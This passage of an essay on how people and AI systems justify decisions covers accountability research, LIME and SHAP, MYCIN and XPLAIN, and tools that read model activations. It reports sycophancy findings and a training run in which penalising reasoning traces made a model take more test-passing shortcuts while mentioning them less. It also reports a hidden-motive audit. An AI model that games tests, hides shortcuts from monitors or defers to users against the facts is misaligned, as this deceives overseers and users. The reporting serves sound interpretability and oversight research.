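A loan officer may give one reason to the customer he refuses and a different one to his manager. The Harvard group's table lists social pressure as a weakness of people and freedom from it as a strength of AI systems. Experiments confirm that people decide and speak differently when they have to justify themselves, though this often improves their decisions. The claim about AI is right for a bank's scoring model but wrong for language models, because developers train them on what people approve of.

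### When having to justify a decision improves it

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify a decision to someone else. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments and reports that accountability has many good effects on how people make decisions. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) write in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that accountability can make people better at estimating probabilities and more attentive to evidence against their own view.

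The effect of accountability depends on the audience. In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to someone whose views they don't know, since they can't just say what the listener wants to hear. Lerner and Tetlock also thought it better for the listener to care about how people reached a decision than about how it turned out.

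Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found the opposite in a forecasting tournament. Over ten months, more than 1,000 people gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which were held accountable for how well they followed guidelines for good forecasting, for their accuracy, for both, or for neither.

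Forecasters who were held accountable did better than the others. Those judged on their accuracy beat those judged on their method, and the gap grew over the ten months. But those judged on their method shared more useful information, which helped readers forecast better.

Chang and colleagues had expected something like this. Earlier research suggested that people stay close to standard practice when someone is judging their method, because following it gives them a defense if things go wrong. This habit protects them from some common mistakes but discourages them from trying anything new.

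A bank can't easily hold a loan officer accountable for his accuracy. It learns whether the customers he approved repaid their loans, but not whether the customers he refused would have, so it mostly has to judge refusals by the reasons he gives.

### Decisions that are easy to defend

Accountability can also make decisions worse. In experiments that Tetlock and Mellers cite, it led people to stick with failing projects they had already invested in and to give weight to details that predicted little. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability almost always influences how people decide, but the influence isn't always good.

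Professionals respond to what their audience will accept. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between pressure that changes what people say they think and pressure that changes how they actually think. The difference matters for fidelity. Suppose a loan officer thinks eight months in a job is long enough to qualify for a loan, but his manager insists on a year. If he refuses a customer with eight months because of the manager's rule and tells her so, the pressure has changed his decision, but his explanation has fidelity. If he refuses her because of her accent and cites the eight months because his manager will accept that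 reason, the pressure has made his explanation false.

The forecasting tournament tested only how accountability affects decisions. Chang and colleagues scored the accuracy of people's forecasts but did not test whether the reasons people wrote down had produced those forecasts. So accountability could improve people's decisions while making their explanations less truthful.

People who use AI systems still face this pressure. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that someone acting on a system's advice may reject the best option for a worse one that is easier to defend in court.

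### Why American juries don't explain their verdicts

American law protects juries from having to explain themselves, partly so that public pressure doesn't push them towards popular but legally wrong verdicts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that letting people challenge a jury's reasoning would prolong trials and reduce public confidence in their results.

The protection has limits. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), a juror reportedly told the other jurors that the defendant was guilty because he was Mexican. The US Supreme Court ruled that courts may look into a jury's discussions when there is clear evidence that a juror relied on racial prejudice to convict.

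The Harvard group saw no need to protect AI systems in this way, because AI systems feel no social pressure. But the practical reason for protection, which is to limit challenges, could still apply, since a model that decides 100,000 loan applications a year could produce a great many of them. Each challenge would take less work, though, because a court can probe a model by rerunning it, without calling 12 jurors back to testify.

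### Why language models have an audience

A bank's scoring model gives an applicant the same score no matter who will read it, because the model has no information about the reader and the bank trained it to predict repayment, not to please anyone. Pressure from the regulator may still affect the bank's staff when they choose a model or word a letter.

Unlike people, language models are trained in part to produce replies that people prefer. Someone comparing two explanations usually can't tell which one matches how the model reached its answer, so she has to judge them by how they look. Her choices can therefore favour plausible explanations even if the model feels no pressure.

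Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it agreed with the user's views. They also found that AI assistants assessed the same argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike it.

Newer models still give way to users. In Wu's experiment, the median model abandoned its choice 91.4% of the time when Wu told it the other reply was much better. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind test in which users gave plausible but wrong advice. The advice cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion rate from 67.4% to 36.0%, and a warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only some of the loss. Bad advice misleads people too, so this drop doesn't prove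 that the model was deferring to the user.

These studies show listeners changing a model's opinions, choices and work, but they don't directly test whether a model gives different listeners different reasons for the same decision. A bank could test this by having a language model refuse a loan application, copying the conversation, and asking for an explanation to the customer in one copy and to a regulator in the other. The wording should differ because the customer and regulator know different things. But if one explanation cites the length of the loan and the other cites the customer's job, the bank should change each fact in turn and see whether the decision changes. A bank can't run the same comparison with a loan officer, who would remember the first explanation when giving the second.

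### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that accidentally showed what can happen when a model's reasoning is judged in training by how it looks. The run did not contribute to Argon or any other released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results.

In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning trace. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces. But solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts not mentioned in the traces rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

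Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, an increase of 26%. About 89 would have appeared in the traces at the start and 80 at the end, while the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. So the 61% drop in wording greatly exaggerates how many shortcuts disappeared from the traces, and it doesn't show that the total rose. Someone who saw only the traces would have thought the problem was going away.

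In a similar run where the training process had no access to the traces, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty on the traces caused the drop. The evidence is only one small run and one comparison, so other models might respond more or less strongly.

A model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Companies have the same problem with people. Tetlock and Mellers describe how H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady earnings growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying in advance for services, which cost the company money.

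Google says it avoids training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that practices like Google's have not much harmed this kind of monitoring so far, but that indirect pressure on the reasoning may be making monitoring harder.

Training on explanations can make them more faithful. Plunkett and colleagues improved models' reports of their preferences by training them on accurate ones. The researchers knew which reports were accurate because they had chosen the preferences themselves. A person who rates a chatbot's explanation rarely has a comparable way to check it.

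### How defending a choice changes people's minds

An explanation shaped to please an audience may still affect what the speaker does next. Peters argues that the reasons people give regulate their later behavior, because others expect them to act on what they said. Researchers have tested part of this idea by tricking people into defending choices they never made.

In 2014 Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated their card trick with photographs of faces and then asked people to choose between the same pairs again. After a swap, people became more likely to choose the face they had rejected. They also rated that face as more attractive when they later saw it alone.

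In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of explaining an answer from the effect of being misled about it. They asked 140 people for their opinions on political issues and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite side. One group only had to confirm the changed answers, while the other also had to argue for them. People corrected about half of the changes.

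Both groups' opinions moved towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among the people who had given arguments. A second experiment, with 232 people, had the same result.

These experiments support Peters's claim that giving reasons can affect what people think later, even if the reasons were false when they gave them. The experiments don't show that this happens because others hold people to what they said, which is central to Peters's argument. The participants may have persuaded themselves. The experiments also measured opinions and preferences, so it is uncertain whether a recruiter who cites experience as her reason will judge the next applicant by experience.

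Arguing for a view can strengthen a person's belief in it, which isn't always welcome. When a researcher planted a view, people moved towards it, and those who argued for it moved further. A loan officer who has to defend a bad decision at length may become more attached to it, as people do with failing projects.

### Models that admit to stereotyping

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied how six language models explained their mistakes. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about ice hockey tickets. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and sex and give their confidence. In most of the tests, Lee then revealed the right answers and asked each model what had led to its choices.

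The table shows how often the models matched correctly without information about where the answers came from. Guessing would get one third right. The last column counts explanations containing "stereotype" or a related word, including some from tests with extra information.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 (19%) |
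| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 (19%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 (2%) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 (60%) |

DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, and began 108 of its 114 by thanking the user. It was also the least accurate and most confident model. Lee concludes that a model can describe its own bias fluently without making better judgments.

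That conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often. Lee's count also doesn't show whether a model was criticising itself each time it used the word, and three short texts are too few to show how often models misjudge writers in general.

The study can't show that DeepSeek failed to learn from its self-criticism. Each test was a separate conversation, so nothing DeepSeek wrote in one could affect its answers in the next. Lee says this and claims only that the explanations were a poor guide to how well the model judged.

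Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether knowing about the bias helps. Before the task, Lee told the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student might for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. The accuracy of DeepSeek, the model that later wrote most about stereotypes, went from 23% to 18%, a drop that could be due to chance. A model's own explanation might work differently from a warning written by Lee.

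### How long a model's reasons last

Lee suggests showing a model the same texts in a new order, in the same conversation, after it has explained its mistakes. But the model would already have seen the correct ages and could copy them. A better test would use new texts by other writers and include a comparison group of conversations in which the model saw the correct ages but did not explain its mistakes. Without that comparison, any improvement might come from seeing the correct answers rather than from explaining the mistakes.

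Even a clear improvement would show only that the explanation helped while it was still in the conversation, since an ordinary language model stores no record of it afterwards. Strandberg and colleagues, by contrast, brought people back after a week and found that their opinions had changed. Peters is therefore right that, for language models without stored memories, giving a reason doesn't regulate later decisions as it can for people.

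A bank could carry a language model's reasons over to later decisions by including them with new applications or using them in further training. The bank would then be regulating the model, and would have to decide which reasons should become rules. To test whether the earlier reasons had any effect, it could run the same new applications many times with and without them and compare the decisions.

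## Explanations added by a separate tool after training

Most scoring models were not designed to produce explanations, but a bank can add an explanation tool later. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected this when they separated the program that explains from the program that decides. Some tools only need to run the model and record its outputs, while others read the numbers inside it.

### Fitting a simple formula to nearby cases

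*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known early tool of the first kind. A short formula may describe how a complex model treats applications similar to the customer's, even though it may not describe how the model treats every application. LIME therefore fits a formula to the model's scores for altered versions of her application, making the versions closest to the original count more. The formula is a weighted sum of a few factors, and the sizes of the weights are the explanation.

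In symbols, if $f$ is the model and $x$ the real case, LIME looks for a simple formula $g$ that makes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

as small as possible. Here $z$ is an altered case, $D$ is its distance from the real one, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk at 50%. She wants a 48-month loan and has been in her job for three years. The tool changes one fact at a time, moving the loan in steps of six months and the job in steps of one year, and gets these risks:

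| Fact changed | Two steps down | One step down | Real case | One step up | Two steps up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan length (36 to 60 months) | 42% | 46% | 50% | 54% | 82% |
| Time in job (1 to 5 years) | 62% | 59% | 50% | 41% | 38% |

Let a case one step away count half as much as the real one, and a case two steps away a sixteenth as much. Because the altered cases lie evenly on both sides of the real one, the best slope for loan length is

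$$\frac{\tfrac12(54-46)+\tfrac1{16}\cdot 2\,(82-42)}{\tfrac12(1+1)+\tfrac1{16}(4+4)}=\frac{9}{1.5}=6.$$

The same sum for time in the job gives −8. So each extra six months on the loan adds about 6 points of risk, and each extra year in the job removes about 8. If the explanation has room for only one reason, it will name the job. (The real LIME draws its altered cases at random, often thousands of them, and changes several facts at once.)

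*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes how LIME removes words from a text, puts them back, and records how the model's probabilities change. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was right on 94% of posts it had not seen, so its accuracy alone gave no reason to suspect a problem. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

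### Where the errors come in

The main reason given in the loan example depends on how much weight the tool gives to more distant cases. If all eight altered cases count equally, the slope for loan length rises to 8.8 and the slope for time in the job shrinks to −6.6, so loan length becomes the main reason. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The model's predicted risk jumps when the loan reaches 60 months, and someone has to decide whether a 60-month loan is "near" a 48-month one. Someone also has to decide how to compare distances, which here means treating a six-month difference in loan length as equal to a one-year difference in time in the job.

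Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured this problem on artificial data where they knew which features decided each outcome. The data had eight features and fell into six groups, each with its own three deciding features. The first three features also determined which group a case belonged to. They ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. LIME tended to pick the features that separated the groups, and for some groups it largely missed the ones that decided the outcome. When they made the neighbourhood ten times narrower for one such case, LIME picked the right features.

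Random sampling adds a second error. Zhang and colleagues found that different runs of Ribeiro and colleagues' method on the same case could pick different features, although Ribeiro and colleagues had called it fairly robust to sampling noise. More samples would reduce this variation but wouldn't help with the choice of neighbourhood.

Some altered cases could not exist. Suppose the model also uses the amount borrowed and the monthly payment. If the tool changes the loan from 48 months to 60 without changing the other two, the customer repays far more than she owes. The model wasn't trained on any loans like this, so its score may mean very little, but the tool still uses that score to work out the formula, as it does with any other.

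Features that tend to occur together can make explanations misleading even when every case is realistic. Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They had no access to it, so they trained their own model to imitate its scores and ran LIME on that model. Race and age were consistently among the top factors, and they concluded that COMPAS probably uses such facts too. Their results don't support that conclusion, because the imitation could be using race as a substitute for something it never received but COMPAS relies on, if that thing is more common in one racial group. LIME's explanation could then be accurate for the imitation but not for COMPAS.

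Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. If a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its brown tint, hiding patches of the picture won't reveal this. A straight-line formula may also fit badly even close to the case, though the tool can measure and report the misfit. In the loan example, a customer considering a 60-month loan would want to know that the first formula predicts a risk of about 62%, while the model gives 82%.

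*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018) argues that some loss is unavoidable when explaining a complex model, because being easy to understand and being faithful "almost always conflict". *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) is more accepting of approximation. Scientists understand the world through idealised models that are literally false, and Páez thinks an approximate model of an AI system can give understanding in the same way. This is a good defence of LIME for an engineer who wants a general idea of how a system behaves, but not for a lender that has to state the actual reason for a refusal.

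### Dividing the credit among several facts

Shapley-value methods, such as the SHAP tool that supplied the figures for the German credit letter, use a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The method starts with a comparison applicant, perhaps an average one, and swaps in the customer's facts one by one. Each fact gets credit for the change in score when it goes in. That change can depend on which facts went in earlier, so the method averages over every possible order. The credits then add up exactly to the difference between the two applicants' scores. With 20 facts, the method would have to score over a million combinations ($2^{20}$), so tools usually estimate the averages. The credits also depend on the choice of comparison applicant, and mixing two people's facts can create impossible applications here too.

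Different methods can disagree about the same refusal. For example, a bank might refuse every loan over 36 months and everyone with less than a year in their job. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, a customer who fails both rules scores 1, compared with 0 for someone who passes both.

- Under the Shapley rule, whichever fact goes in first gets all the credit, so on average each gets one half.
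- A LIME-style formula fitted to the four possible combinations gives each fact one third, if a case with one change counts half as much as the real one and a case with both changes a quarter.
- A test that changes one fact at a time gives both facts zero, because she still fails the other rule.

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The Shapley figures describe what separates her from a successful applicant. The zeros mean that fixing only one problem won't get her the loan. A lender that can choose its method therefore has some choice over its explanation, unless it has to state what the figures measure.

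### Checking that the explanation depends on the model

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. The tester replaces the numbers the model learned in training with random ones and produces the map again. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a map that stays the same can't be explaining anything about the model. It might only trace the outlines of objects, which would look sensible to a person whatever the model had learned.

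This sanity check catches only complete failures. LIME would probably pass, because its formula comes from the model's answers and would change with them, but LIME can still give the wrong main reason. Researchers have since asked similar questions about tools that describe language models.

### Reasons that only had to sound human

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a program to explain a game-playing system's moves as a person would have explained them. They called this "AI rationalization" and wrote that the explanations need not reflect how the system decided.

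Ehsan and colleagues argued for this approach on the grounds that people also make up plausible reasons when pressed, and that others accept these as some insight into the speaker's thinking. They expected such explanations to be easy for non-experts to follow, to build rapport and to be fast enough for someone working alongside a robot. They thought other tools could supply more accuracy if people needed it.

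The game was *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, which gave 225 pairs of moves and remarks. The researchers turned these into rules for generating similar remarks, and trained a translation program to turn the game state and the move into a sentence. On three maps, its sentences matched the right rule 69% to 80% of the time. Always choosing the most common rule would have matched 17% to 20% of the time.

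Those figures measure whether a sentence suited the situation. They don't show why the game-playing system acted as it did, because the remarks came from human players who had their own reasons.

Ehsan and colleagues had 53 people watch three robots make identical moves. One robot gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave rationalizations. One wrote of learning "what it's doing and why", and another of getting into its mind. The rationalizations gave neither of them access to the robot's actual reasoning. The researchers told their readers that they did not claim the rationalizations were accurate, but a user who only hears the robot would have no way of knowing this.

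### Turning a model's activations into text

Tools that read a model's internal state can in principle do better. Between taking in words and producing them, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method Anthropic developed for translating activations into English.

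The tool uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. The verbalizer gets more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, while the reconstructor is trained directly on its errors. This training doesn't require people to label what each activation means, which is useful because nobody knows the correct labels.

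If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The method scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. At 0.7, the error is 30% as large as it would be from always guessing the average.

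The score doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. So the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which was already enough to reach a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbalizer for straying far from that style.

The texts have led researchers to findings they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English and paired with untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning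 the conflict. The texts indicated that the model had used an answer it had worked out beforehand, and a separate method of tracing its components supported this explanation.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a harder test, in which an AI auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the texts and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for looking inside the model. That is a large improvement, but even with the texts, the auditor missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts.

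### Editing the text to test it

The researchers also tested some descriptions by changing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's processing. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended on "mouse" or "house", though the change worked only about half the time.

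This might only mean that adding "mouse" to a model's processing makes it write "mouse". A second test avoided that problem by using a model that had to give an odd number but usually gave an even one, because its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The researchers edited the texts to replace the reward with a penalty, without saying that odd numbers were better. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of this kind worked less well.

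Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the texts capture a belief the model had before it chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the edit acts much like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The test would then show that this internal state influences the choice, but not whether "belief" is the right word for it.

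### Why good reconstruction doesn't make every sentence true

The texts contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check the statements about what the model had read. For a passage on Korean historical records, the text named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstruction improved. Statements were right more often when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several points in a passage. Anthropic therefore advises reading the texts for themes and confirming any findings by other methods.

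Better reconstruction doesn't remove the falsehoods because a description can identify something without being accurate about it. "The man in the grey coat who stole the bicycle" may lead the police to the intended man even if he stole nothing. Suppose a verbalizer writes "a refused loan application; the model is refusing because the job is new." The first half might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If the model is really refusing because of the postcode, the second half is false, but the score won't necessarily fall. It may even rise if words about jobs move the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

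Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own measurements fit this argument. Deleting a true statement hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so the score depends partly on truth. But deleting a false statement on a related topic hurt more than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that false statements can help reconstruction if they are close to the subject. Both trends were noisy.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested separately whether descriptions identify an activation and whether they describe it correctly. Given an activation, the reconstructor had to choose between that activation's description and one from a different conversation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard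 error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from chance. Denamganaï points out that training never rewards a description for ruling out a similar false one.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in texts about a small Qwen model. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that was known to be present. Still, the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the general topic, because it held up when Dingeto paraphrased the texts and fell sharply when he hid the words that carried their content.

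Both studies used publicly released tools for particular models, and the ones Anthropic uses on its larger models may do better. Both also checked claims about the input, which are easier to check than claims about the model's processing. If an explanation says a model refused a loan because of the postcode, rereading the application won't show whether that is true. Checking it requires intervening in the model's processing, as in the tests with the rabbit and the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests routinely editing the claim about the cause to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the model can be pushed in the direction of that change and its behaviour compared with what the claim predicts.

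A counterpart to Adebayo and colleagues' sanity check tests whether a verbalizer only rewrites the text that the model is reading and ignores what is particular to the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 12 models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Verbalizers built for the original models, with no further training, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Their output therefore did change with the model, although the hints might have revealed some of the words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used a verbalizer to describe the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, which should remove much of what comes from the text alone. This recovered the word for most of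 the models in that study.

Compute limits how much anyone can check. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A tool compared with a human expert

Suppose the bank asks a senior colleague why a loan officer refused a customer. She can read the file, and she knows the bank's rules and how loan officers tend to think. But she has to infer his reasons from outside, as LIME does with a model. This is hard even with plenty of evidence. In Morris and colleagues' study, paid observers did worse at it than the people they observed.

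Unlike those observers, an explanation tool can set new choices to test its guesses. In 2016, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one decision by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered cases. The loan officer would lose patience after a few dozen altered cases, and he would remember the earlier ones.

Access also lets users ask follow-up questions. Weld describes a user checking a program that has correctly identified a fish in a photograph. LIME suggests that the program is relying on the background, so the user asks which training pictures influenced the answer most, then removes the background and runs the program again. The colleague can ask the loan officer follow-up questions too, but his answers are more of the testimony she is trying to check. With a language model, an investigator can even alter the internal state that supposedly caused the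 answer.

The colleague has an advantage over LIME in that she may suspect a reason that isn't on the form, such as the customer's accent, because she has heard the officer talk about other customers. LIME can only vary the features someone gives it. A verbalizer can describe anything that language can express, which also means it can invent details.

How much people can learn about a model using a tool depends on their access to the model. The bank can run its own model as often as it likes, and a company that trained a language model can read its activations. An expert working for the customer may get only the letter and the one decision, and would then know less about the model than the colleague knows about the officer.

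## Building explanation into a system from the design stage

An explanation tool added after training has to work out reasons that nobody recorded while building the system. Programmers in the 1970s seemed to have an easier task, because they wrote their programs' rules themselves. Their "expert systems" applied hundreds of rules gathered from specialists and could explain a conclusion by displaying the rules that led to it. These explanations had high fidelity, but users also wanted information that the rules did not contain.

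### Rules without reasons

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that its explanations grew out of a command Edward Shortliffe had added for finding faults, which displayed the current rule in LISP, a programming language. The team realised that showing doctors the same rules in English would partly justify the program's questions.

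Whenever MYCIN asked for a fact, the doctor could type "WHY". In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed "WHY" three times. MYCIN replied that the answer would help show whether the patient's immune system was suppressed, that this would help show whether the patient had received steroids, and that steroids would make certain bacteria more likely causes of the meningitis.

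Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes how researchers tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this reason, so nobody had included it, and a student who asked why could only get the rule back.

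Some true explanations of why MYCIN asked a question would have been useless. MYCIN tried its rules in the order people had entered them, and that order often determined which question it asked first. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true explanation was that one rule had a lower number than another.

When Clancey and colleagues asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't. Other explanations helped students remember a rule even though they weren't true. For example, medical students learned that "bacteria eat glucose", which reminded them that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, but biologists have discredited that account.

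Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey regarded a stored reason as a record that let others see why someone had written a rule, and improve the rule. He no longer regarded it as objective proof that the rule was correct.

### A program that kept its design reasons

Swartout (1983) tried to capture these reasons automatically in *XPLAIN*. He tested the approach on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not much larger than its effective dose.

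In 1979 Swartout had medical students and junior doctors try the program, and he recorded their questions. Some were about how it calculated something, some were about why its advice was reasonable, and others were about what the program was asking them. One user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included kidneys that were stable but abnormal.

The original program could answer only questions about how it calculated things, by translating its own code into English. If a patient had high calcium, it reported setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, but it couldn't explain what calcium had to do with the dose. It also reported bookkeeping steps that no doctor would think about.

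XPLAIN got around this by writing the advice program itself and keeping a record of how it did so:

1. People gave it medical facts. For example, low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a deadly rhythm.
2. They also gave it general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug if something about the patient makes its harmful effects worse.
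3. XPLAIN started from the goal of giving digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating poisoning, it searched the facts for anything that fitted the principle, and found low potassium and high calcium.
4. It wrote a check for each of these and saved the chain of goals, principles and facts behind it.

When a doctor asked why the new program requested a potassium level, the program gave the explanation about the heart's rhythm. If the doctor then asked about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium. XPLAIN still couldn't help with users' confusion over terms such as "stable".

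Swartout rejected the much simpler method of attaching a prewritten explanation to each part of the program. If programmers change the code but forget to update the text, the explanation will describe something the program no longer does. A bank that writes its refusal letters from fixed templates runs the same risk each time it changes its scoring model.

XPLAIN's method doesn't work for a model that learns from data. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how neural networks learn, but not what they learn. Nobody at the bank decided that a 60-month loan should add 32 points of risk, so there is no rationale to record. The bank can still record the decisions its staff did make, such as what the model should predict, which past loans it should learn from and which facts it may use.

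### Deciding who needs which explanation

Suppose the bank wants a new system that reads two years of payments from an applicant's current account, perhaps 3,000 of them, and estimates the risk that she won't repay. Before anyone builds it, the bank has to decide what it will need to explain.

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose that designers write down whose understanding matters, what those people should understand, and why. They point out that a materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their own purposes without knowing the same things. For the bank, the list might look like this:

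| Who asks | Question | What the bank must prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did you refuse me, and what would change that? | The main reasons, and a way to test changes to her application |
| Complaints officer | Did the system misread her account? | What the system took each payment to mean |
| Engineer | Where else will it make this mistake? | The training data and earlier versions |
| Court or regulator | Did her ethnicity affect the decision? | Ethnicity data for a test group, and a model that others can run |

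Sheh and Monteath argue that researchers neglect the engineer's question of how a model came to use the facts of a case as it did. Most tools explain only how it used them. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, its operators need to know what in the training data caused the mistake, because that may show where it will happen again. Sheh and Monteath think a rough explanation from outside the decision process is good enough when a household robot surprises its owner, but for investigations and legal compliance they want the explanation to come from the process that made the decision.

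One design pattern Zhu and colleagues suggest is to give different audiences different views of the same evidence. This would help with the problem of a loan officer who gives one reason to the customer and another to his manager. The letter to the applicant and the report to the regulator could differ in detail, but the bank would have to produce both from the same record.

Zhu and colleagues also warn that people may find an explanation clear, or feel confident about it, without understanding it. The bank could check understanding by showing applicants a letter and asking which of two changes would get the loan approved. The proposal's two worked cases are hypothetical, and nobody has yet tested whether systems built this way are easier to understand.

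### Whether the bank needs a complex model

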